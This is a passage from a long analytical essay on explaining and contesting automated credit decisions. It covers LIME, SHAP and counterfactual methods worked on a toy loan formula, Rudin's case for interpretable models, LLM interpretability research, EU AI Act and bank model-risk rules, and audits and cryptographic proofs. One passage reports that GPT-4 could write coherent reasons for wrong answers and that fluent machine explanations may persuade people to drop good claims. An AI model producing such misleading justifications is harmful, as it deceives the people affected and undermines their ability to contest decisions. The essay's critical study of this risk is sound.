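|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person look at my file? | Need not say | Yes, this is central | Partly, through the effect of the processing on the decision |
| What counted against me? | Yes, the principal items | Yes, as far as they are main elements | Yes |
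| Would one missed payment instead of two have been enough? | No | Probably not | Possibly, depending on how courts read "logic" |
| Can I get a new decision? | No right to one | No right to one | Yes, a right to request a review |

A bank that operates in both markets can't satisfy these laws by translating one letter. The American notice would not explain the logic to a European consumer, and the European account could bury the principal reasons that American law requires the bank to state plainly. The letters also require different work from the people who build the model. The bank can describe the system's role from its own procedures, but it can rank the reasons or explain the logic only if someone can establish what the model did with the applicant's data.

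## The case for models that people can understand

The bank could write all three letters because its model is a short sum. Suppose it replaces that sum with a model that uses ninety facts about each applicant and is built from gradient-boosted trees. This technique, common in lending, adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. The bank could still publish every tree or send the applicant a letter, but supporters of understandable models think disclosure and a right to reasons are of little use until somebody can work out what the model does.

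Understanding a model can also reveal dangers that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records learned a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them, so predictions based on the rule would have scored well in a test on past records. Sending those patients home would have been disastrous. The researchers had to assume that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others they couldn't see, so they decided against using it on patients.

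Researchers who want understandable models disagree about how to get them. Many keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation. Others, led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would not use a complex model for high-stakes decisions if a simple one performs well enough.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a post-hoc method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It treats the complex model f as a sealed box that returns an output for any input. To explain the output for one applicant x, LIME invents many similar applicants, runs each through f and fits a simple model g to the results, giving the closest ones the most weight. It chooses the g that minimises

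Σₖ w(x, xₖ) × [f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)]² + Ω(g)

where xₖ is the k-th invented applicant and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. The weight is w(x, xₖ) = exp(−D(x, xₖ)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two applicants and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

With the original loan formula and no penalty, LIME would return the bank's own figures: 0.05 per thousand euros of income, −0.8 per missed payment and 0.2 per year at the address. The formula is linear, so LIME's linear model can match it exactly everywhere.

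The method becomes useful when the model is not linear. Suppose the bank counts years at an address only up to five. Near the refused applicant, who has one year, LIME would still give 0.2 per year. Near an applicant with ten years it would give 0, since another year would make no difference. Both are correct local explanations of the same model. If σ is large, however, the invented applicants will fall on both sides of the five-year limit, and LIME will give the refused applicant a figure between 0 and 0.2 that is not exactly right for anyone.

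### SHAP

LIME's figures are slopes, which describe what would happen if an input changed slightly. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead assigns each input a share of the whole output, an approach called *feature attribution*. The shares are relative to a baseline, usually the average output for some group of people.

Suppose this bank's average applicant has an income of 40, 0.5 missed payments and five years at the address, which gives a score of 1.6. The refused applicant scored −1.0, so SHAP divides the drop of 2.6 among the inputs.

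It borrows its rule from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S stands for each group of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the expected score when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do across the baseline group. The fraction in front makes the result an average over every order in which one could switch the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values.

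For the loan formula there are eight groups:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Income | 1.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.4 |
| Address | 0.8 |
| Income and missed payments | −0.2 |
| Income and address | 0.2 |
| Missed payments and address | −0.4 |
| All three | −1.0 |

To find the share of missed payments, SHAP compares each row without them to the matching row with them. The weights are 1/3 when missed payments come first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which they come second, and 1/3 when they come last:

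1/3 × (0.4 − 1.6) + 1/6 × (−0.2 − 1.0) + 1/6 × (−0.4 − 0.8) + 1/3 × (−1.0 − 0.2) = −1.2

The same calculation gives −0.6 for income and −0.8 for the address. The three shares add up to −2.6, which is exactly the change from 1.6 to −1.0.

The averaging matters when inputs interact. It changes nothing in that calculation because all the differences equal −1.2. Suppose the bank deducts a further 0.6 from anyone who has both two missed payments and less than two years at their address. Neither input alone causes this deduction. If SHAP uses the average applicant as its baseline, it splits the 0.6 equally, which brings the amount attributed to missed payments to −1.5 and the amount attributed to the address to −1.1.

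The number of groups doubles with every added input. Three inputs make eight groups, but thirty make more than a billion. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as trees.

People choose the baseline, and their choice can change the ranking. If the baseline were the average applicant at the American bank in the earlier example, SHAP would give the address the largest share (−1.4) and missed payments only the second largest (−1.2).

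### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation needs no baseline group. The method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 looks for an altered applicant x′ who would get the desired output y′ and who differs as little as possible from the real one. It minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d(x, x′) is the sum of the changes in all inputs, each divided by a scale so that euros, payments and years can be compared. The three researchers suggested using each input's typical spread in the data as its scale.

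The loan requires a score of at least 0, so the task is to find the smallest change that reaches it. Suppose the bank counts €10,000 of income, one missed payment and three years at an address each as one unit of distance.

| Altered applicant, otherwise unchanged | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment and two years at the address | 0 | 1.33 |
| One missed payment and an income of €32,000 | 0 | 1.40 |
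| Six years at the address | 0 | 1.67 |
| Income of €48,000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| No missed payments | 0.6 | 2.00 |

The nearest counterfactual combines two changes, which is good news for an applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment. Removing the error would not change the decision today, but it would after the applicant has spent another year at the same address.

The order of the rows depends on the units. If the bank treated one year at an address as a full unit, waiting a year would count as a change of 1.0 instead of 0.33, and the small pay rise would move to the top. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) notes that results depend on the distance measure and on assumptions about which inputs a person can change independently. For example, somebody who moves to another city for a job that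 pays €48,000 also resets their years at the address to zero, which takes 0.2 off the score, and the bank refuses them again. Developers therefore often tell the search which inputs to hold fixed, or use software such as DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals so that people can pick a realistic one.

### Why the two kinds of explanation suggest different lessons

An applicant who received the SHAP shares would conclude that missed payments mattered most and income least. They might reasonably turn down a better-paid job, even though the counterfactuals show that a high enough salary alone would get them the loan and clearing one missed payment would not.

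The two sets of figures are consistent because they measure different gaps. SHAP explains the 2.6-point difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's score of 1.6, which is far more than the bank requires. Counterfactuals show what would have to change for the applicant to be approved, which takes only 1.0 more points. Raising the applicant's income to the average of €40,000 would remove the whole of income's share of the 2.6-point difference but still leave the score at −0.4, below the cutoff.

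So the choice of method should depend on who will use the result. An auditor who sees the address take 0.8 points off one application after another has reason to ask whether the bank is penalising tenants. The counterfactual "wait another year" hides that problem, but it is probably worth more to the applicant than any ranking. American notices, which give principal reasons, are closer to attributions, while the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data was a counterfactual. A bank that buys one tool to comply with both laws may therefore find that it needs a second.

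### Rudin's argument for using simple models

Rudin considers most of this work misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading it usually can't tell which group their case is in.

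Rudin's main example is criminal justice. COMPAS, the Northpointe software that ProPublica examined in Florida, can draw on more than 100 items about a defendant. Rudin and colleagues trained a program on the Florida data to find the best short list of rules, and it found one that predicts a new arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
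- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everybody else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it in a few seconds and see if the court has the wrong number of previous offences. In a secret calculation with more than a hundred inputs, a clerk's typing error may go unnoticed. Questionable features, such as the harsher treatment of young men, are also easy to see in the rule list, and a legislature could debate whether to allow them.

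The argument about faithfulness is strongest against methods that replace the model with an imitation, as LIME does, and much weaker against counterfactuals. "With an income of €48,000 you would have got the loan" is far simpler than a model with hundreds of trees, yet the bank can confirm that it is completely true by running the model once. It covers only one point, though, so it doesn't tell the applicant whether €47,000 would have been enough. This may satisfy someone who wants to know what to do next, but not someone who wants to know whether the whole model is sensible, like the doctors in the pneumonia project.

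Another objection is that "interpretable" models can be hard to interpret. A weighted sum of 500 inputs is no easier to grasp than a small neural network, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Even a short formula may not lead to better decisions. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a clear model with only two inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the inner workings made people worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

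### Does a simple model cost accuracy?

If simple models predict badly, following Rudin's advice would cause harm, some of it to borrowers and patients. DARPA's programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with a chart on which the most accurate techniques were the least explainable. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data.

One of the best-known tests comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required teams to build a complex model from real home-equity loan records and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin reported in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1% on this data, which was within the margin of error.

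Larger comparisons have since supported Rudin for data in tables, which is how banks, courts and benefit offices mostly hold their records. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, like the loan formula but with curves instead of straight lines, and a person can look at each curve separately. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

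Rudin's group has also offered an explanation for why simple models can be about as accurate as complicated ones. For most datasets, many different models have nearly the same accuracy, and if this set is large, it probably includes a simple one. Lesia Semenova and colleagues argued in 2023 that noisy outcomes make the set larger. Whether somebody repays a loan, for example, depends partly on a future illness or job loss, which an application form can't record, so a complicated model can't predict repayment much better than a simple one.

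In other studies, models that are harder to understand performed better. In *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (2021), Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain used records from a large Spanish bank to estimate that a bank using boosted trees instead of a simpler regression could hold between 12.4% and 17% less regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature*. This neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree models on datasets with up to 10,000 rows, but people cannot read its predictions off a set of curves.

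The evidence supports Rudin's position as a starting assumption for tabular data, but not as a universal rule. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model is often too small to measure. But even a slight loss can cost a bank with a large loan book millions, which explains why lenders and critics can read the same percentages differently. Rudin also proposed a weaker rule that fits this evidence well. Any organisation that introduces a complex model would have to report how accurate an interpretable one would have been, and would then have to show what the complexity achieves.

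### Inside large language models

Rudin's remedy is not available for tasks that involve reading or writing free text, because no model that people can understand directly performs nearly as well as a large language model. A bank that uses a large language model to read applicants' letters and bank statements can't replace it with a scorecard without changing the task.

Interpretability researchers therefore try to identify the network's own internal steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows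 that the model used the step to produce its answer.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks applied the idea to hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models screen job applicants, and interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex when the instructions included realistic details about the employer. They then found the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case, and the models otherwise worked nearly as well as before.

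This work adds a way to find and change something inside a model that nobody could read as a whole. An engineer could use it to test whether a loan model responds to an applicant's ethnicity. It does not yet give the bank a complete list of reasons for a refusal, and only specialists with access to the model's internals can use it.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

European law also aims most of its explanation duties at professionals. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of these duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act: technical documentation, instructions for deployers, and explanations under Article 86, the only layer that reaches affected people such as loan applicants.

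Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a provider must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its results and use them properly. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If a software company sold the bank its scoring system, the instructions might state that the system predicts default less accurately for people who recently arrived in the country.

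Article 13 is titled "Transparency and provision of information to deployers", although its passage on interpreting output concerns interpretability. One reason is that recital 27 already places explainability inside transparency. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, note that the Act uses "transparency" broadly, for documentation and system capabilities as well as for the information that lets deployers interpret an output. Article 13 therefore contains two kinds of duty. The provider must give instructions to the customer, though not to the public. It must also design the system so that the customer's staff can make sense of the output, and it can't meet this duty by supplying more documentation for a system that nobody can interpret.

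It is less clear how much understanding the design requirement demands. On a modest reading, the bank's staff can interpret a score of −1.0 if they know that applicants with scores below zero have defaulted at a high rate. On a more demanding reading, they must also be able to find out why this applicant got −1.0. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems may lack that ability.

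The article also ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it need not build a system that lets the bank write explanations to applicants. A bank that expects to write them should require such a system in the purchase contract.

Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply it in such a way that supervisors can, as appropriate and proportionate,

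- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily (*automation bias*),
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools,
- disregard or reverse the output, and
- stop the system.

The bank's credit officer can't sensibly reverse a refusal without some idea of what the score leaves out. An officer who knows that the formula counts only years at the current address could approve an applicant who has just moved after two decades in the same house. But the apartment-price experiments suggest that showing the officer more of the model may not make its errors easier to spot, so a provider would need to test its explanations on the people who will use them.

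Both articles focus on organisations, which Hummel and colleagues see as a weakness. They are developing software that helps coordinators of an intensive care unit decide which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. It predicts, for example, how much longer each patient will need to stay. The hospital is the deployer, but a coordinator has to understand the prediction, often within minutes, and the decision affects the patient. Hummel and colleagues observe that the Act contains no technical requirements based on the coordinator's needs, and they want XAI researchers to represent those needs when companies put the law into practice.

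The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must cover the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. It must also assess the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output, and record any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements, which include accuracy as well as transparency. A company that chose boosted trees over an additive model because they were slightly more accurate would have to record that decision. This requirement comes close to Rudin's weaker rule, but Annex IV doesn't oblige the company to build the simpler model and measure the difference.

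These provisions do not forbid complex models, and a provider may combine one with SHAP or a similar tool. The provisions also do not apply yet. They have been postponed to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I.

### Model-risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors had a reason to care about understandable models long before the AI Act. A bank that lends using a faulty model can lose a great deal of money, a danger supervisors call *model risk*.

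The European Central Bank (ECB) comes closest to putting the burden of proof on those who choose complex models. Its guide to internal models covers the models that large banks use to calculate their regulatory capital. In July 2025 the ECB (2025) revised the guide to clarify that machine learning models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The consultancy Management Solutions reports in *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* that the latest update, which it dates to June 2026, keeps these expectations. The guide can affect ordinary loans, because EU law requires banks that calculate capital with their own ratings to use those ratings when approving credit too. A bank that wanted the capital savings in the Spanish study would have to convince the ECB that it understands the boosted trees behind them.

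Some supervisors worry that such expectations could be too strict. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors around the world, describes explainability as essential for accountability, compliance and consumer trust, and notes that complex models offer little of it. According to a summary on the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, strict model-risk rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better risk management. The paper proposes requiring more explainability for more important uses, so a system that makes decisions about customers would need more than an internal chatbot. Rudin would presumably welcome the prohibition where a simpler model predicts equally well.

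The United States has moved towards fewer requirements. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and recommends that independent experts with enough standing to force changes challenge each important model. Where a bank can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance lists "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as options that may be more practical.

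The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that turned away thousands of reliable tenants might look quite safe if it didn't hurt the bank's profits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

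The April guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents. On 4 November the OCC filled part of this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. In line with a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, rather than where the technology is more sophisticated.

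Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk, alongside others such as autonomy and whether the bank can reverse a decision. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it acknowledges that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain and that using such a system doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. An American bank that uses a language model to refuse loans must therefore still tell each refused applicant the principal reasons, even though no supervisor has told it to use a model from which it can obtain them.

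## The case for justification, audit and appeal instead

Suppose the bank does everything that advocates of the three ideas ask. It publishes its formula, keeps it simple enough for anyone to check, and writes to tell the refused applicant that two missed payments took 1.6 points off the score. The letter describes the model accurately, but both missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. With the correct record, the applicant would have scored 0.6 and got the loan.

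Or suppose the formula also deducted 0.7 from every woman's score. The score of a woman with no missed payments, an income of 28 and one year at her address would fall from 0.6 to −0.1. The bank could explain this refusal accurately, but the deduction would still breach EU equality law, which forbids sex discrimination in financial services.

The points for time at address are a harder case. If they put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, they are lawful only when the bank has a good enough reason for using them, such as evidence that they predict repayment and that nothing less harmful would work as well. Neither the formula nor the letter contains that evidence.

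Critics of transparency, explainability and explanation rights argue that the law should focus on whether decisions are right and how people can get wrong ones changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. That information need not concern the model's internal logic, because the error may lie elsewhere. For example, the applicant with the namesake needs payment records more than an explanation of the formula.

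### The burden on the applicant

A right to explanation helps only those who use it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, pointed out that even ordinary requests for personal data take a lot of time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. They expected even fewer people to ask for explanations. Someone who gets an explanation must then spot the fault and pursue a complaint, often without legal aid. The fault may be visible only in data on all customers, and the explanation may come too late to help the person who asked for it.

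Edwards and Veale call the danger a "transparency fallacy", by analogy with consent. Privacy law relied on people agreeing to the use of their data, but people now mostly agree by clicking on a policy without reading it. A right to explanation could likewise become a formality that only looks like a remedy.

Edwards and Veale would shift the work from individuals to organisations, with companies assessing their systems before using them and consumer groups bringing complaints. The GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and it allows member states to let such bodies act without being asked. Edwards and Veale were more doubtful about voluntary certification, because certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify and a strict one risks losing those companies to a more lenient rival.

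They also doubted that individuals could coordinate their requests well enough to expose an unfair system. The Uber drivers have since shown that this is possible, but organisations supported them, and Uber was fined only six years after the complaint. Their success is better evidence for relying on strong organisations than for relying on drivers to make requests alone.

### Proving that the bank kept to its rule

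Publishing the formula would not prove that the bank used it. A customer might still suspect that an employee had changed a weight or singled them out by name. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because reading code is a poor way to find out what a program does. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learns, not the rule it learned. Disclosure can also do harm, such as by showing tax cheats which entries trigger an audit.

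Kroll and colleagues want systems that can prove what they call *procedural regularity*, meaning that the operator applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. Their method starts with a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. A common way to make one uses a hash function H, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find two files with the same string. The bank writes down its rule m, picks a long random number r and publishes

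c = H(r, m)

The string c reveals nothing about the formula, but the bank can no longer change the formula without being caught. If a court later orders the bank to reveal r and m, anyone can recompute c and check that it matches. The bank's rule is so short that, without the random number, a competitor could run millions of plausible formulas through H until one produced c.

For each applicant, the bank also publishes commitments to the inputs x and the result y. It then adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here, the proof shows that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed result. In simple versions, the checker poses random challenges, and a cheat has at most a 50% chance of passing each one. After 40 challenges, the chance of fooling the checker is below one in a trillion. Newer versions fit the proof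 into one small file.

In the loan case, the bank would give the applicant the keys to their own two envelopes. The applicant could see that the bank had used an income of 28, two missed payments and one year at the address, and could check that the rule sealed in January refuses someone with those figures. Every other customer's proof would refer to the same sealed rule. The bank would not have to reveal any of its weights.

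Kroll and colleagues also suggest proving that a rule has particular properties, such as that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. The bank could not produce that proof if its rule deducted points for women, so requiring the proof would expose the deduction.

Lenders could soon use such tools. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The researchers proved the size of a model's demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, without revealing the model or the customers' data. They split the applications into 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The combined figure was within 0.0029 of the true one. However, the test covered only one kind of model and one task, and a placeholder code in the data distorted the fairness figure until the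 researchers noticed it.

A proof guarantees the calculation but not the facts that go into it, so the namesake's two payments would still produce a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. If landlords evict one ethnic group more often than another, a rule that counts years at an address will carry that disparity into lending even if the bank applies it consistently, so someone has to check the results.

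### How a result came about and why it is acceptable

Górski argues that someone refused a loan needs a legal justification, and draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification* consists of the reasons for accepting it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing by the fire, but chemists accepted it because it fitted their experiments.

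Judges similarly justify their decisions by giving the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. Nobody expects them to publish a record of their brain activity or mood, but Górski thinks XAI tools often offer the equivalent of such a record. Judges may follow an expert witness, but they cannot justify a ruling just by writing that the expert has decided. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit agency's score to the same standard.

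A justification for refusing the loan would therefore set out the established facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the steps from these to the refusal. The applicant could challenge any part of it, for example by arguing that the missed payments were someone else's, that the bank misread its own policy, or that the conclusion doesn't follow. The bank would also have to defend treating time at address as a relevant economic circumstance, whereas a technical account would only list the points given for it.

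Górski finds this standard in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. That reading is generous, because "significance and effects" can just as easily mean how much the score counted, which a lender can state without defending it. The directive has applied for only a few weeks, so courts have had little chance to choose between the two readings.

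Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and ask what reasons do in law. They identify four functions:

- Having to give reasons makes decision-makers more careful, which leads to better and fairer decisions.
- Reasons help people to challenge a decision.
- Giving reasons treats people as autonomous human beings.
- Reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

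In their view, machine-generated explanations fail at the first function because a model is under no pressure from colleagues or higher courts, and the explanation is written only after the model has produced its output. They largely fail at the second because current methods produce clues that experts must interpret. As for the third, it is doubtful that a machine can show respect for anyone.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most about the fourth function, because machines perform it too well. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could write coherent reasons for wrong answers. They also cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A fluent letter might therefore persuade the applicant to give up a good claim.

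Their first point is overstated, because the people who build a model and choose its inputs can be embarrassed even if the model can't. The American duty to name reasons, for instance, puts pressure on scorecard designers as well as branch managers. The warning about persuasive explanations is stronger, and it applies to justifications too. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they offer no alternative.

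### Duties that act on the decision

Existing law already contains several duties of the kind these critics want. The first to apply is the impact assessment. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, before a controller begins processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess that processing. It must also consult the regulator if the risk remains high. Edwards and Veale cite draft guidance from EU regulators that requires an assessment where processing meets at least two of a list of conditions. The loan formula meets two, since it scores people and makes automated decisions with significant effects. The bank does not have to publish the assessment.

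Article 27 of the AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The bank would have to describe how it will use the system, who might be harmed and how, who will supervise the system, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It would then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

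Article 27 is among the provisions postponed to December 2027. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the July 2026 amendments also introduced "greater allowances" for these assessments. Since the new duties mostly exempt systems already on the market, ECNL, a European civil-society organisation, predicted in its critique *AI Omnibus* that providers would rush to release non-compliant systems before the deadline.

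Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound most federal departments since 2019. A department that wants to use software to make or support decisions about people must fill in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and must publish the result. Qualified experts must review systems at level II and above, and a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The duty to explain also increases with the level. At level I, a general account on a website can be enough. At level II, people can ask for an explanation of a refusal, and at levels III and IV they receive one with the refusal. The directive does not cover banks, but it shows that a government can combine assessment, review and explanation.

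Independent audits are rarer. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for one every year and give the auditors access to their data and premises. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. But the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, and Colorado's 2026 act dropped the impact assessments that its 2024 act had required.

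Human review is the most direct way to change an individual outcome. Someone reviewing the refused loan can phone the previous lender and learn that it has no record of the applicant. But a reviewer who sees only the score and the same faulty file will probably confirm the refusal.

Public bodies have long had to give reasons as well, though the duty varies. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes it on EU institutions. German administrative law requires written decisions to state the main factual and legal grounds, but exempts those issued with automatic equipment where the circumstances do not call for reasons. English law imposes no general duty, although many statutes and court rulings create one for particular decisions.

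French law addresses algorithms specifically. Edwards and Veale describe an act of 2016 and a decree of 2017 that require authorities to tell people, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision. Authorities must also disclose the data it used and their source, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out. These duties also cover software that only supports an official's decision. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, because the authority must be able to explain in detail how it applied the algorithm to the person.

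The remedies differ in which of the three bad decisions they would catch.

| Remedy | Namesake's missed payments | Deduction for women | Points for time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | Yes, if the applicant spots the error | Yes | Shows the points but not whether they are lawful |
| Proof that the bank applied its sealed rule | Only if the applicant checks the inputs | Only if the bank must also prove that sex makes no difference | No, unless the bank must also prove figures for each group |
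| Impact assessment | No, but it can lead to better checks on data | Yes, if done honestly | Possibly |
| Independent audit | Only if auditors check individual files | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer looks beyond the file | Only if the reviewer knows the rule and can set it aside | Only if the reviewer knows the rule and can set it aside |
| Legal justification | Yes, if the bank verifies its facts | Yes, because no lawful reason exists | Yes, because the bank must defend them |

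### What the replacements depend on

Defenders of transparency rightly reply that audits need disclosure. Edwards and Veale concede that a watchdog can do little without access to training data, inputs, outputs and models. They knew of no reported UK case in which a court had ordered disclosure of a decision-support system's source code. In a 1993 Scottish land dispute, a tribunal gave little weight to a rent calculated by computer because it could not tell how the figure had been reached.

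A later British case shows how an audit duty can force an authority to investigate the software it uses. UK public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups protected by equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but said this did not excuse the police from doing their own checks. An authority in that position must either obtain the information or not use the system.

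This reply supports disclosure to auditors, though not necessarily to everyone. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce what even auditors have to see, but somebody must still decide which property the bank should prove and check that the data are sound. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recommends a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, the institutional approach that Edwards and Veale favour. It also lists opacity and people's ignorance that AI is being used on them among the factors that make harm more likely.

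The reply that appeals need reasons is also largely right, but the reasons need not be technical. The applicant with the namesake needs only the inputs, the woman with the deduction needs the rule, and the tenants need figures for many customers. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. A person can reassess a case without the model's reasons, but the applicant is unlikely to know to bring payment records unless someone has mentioned missed payments. Explanations don't settle such an appeal, however. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) examines explanations that name conditions sufficient for a model's result. These can reveal a conflict with what people accept as a good reason, but they support only a limited form of contestation.

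The most damaging reply is that someone can write a justification without looking at the model. The bank could tell the applicant that an income of €28,000 and two missed payments make the loan too risky. But the neighbour with the same income and missed payments got a loan because of six years at one address, so the stated reasons don't explain why the bank treated the two differently. Such a justification sounds responsible and may be lawful, but it would hide the only part of the formula that the tenants might want to challenge.

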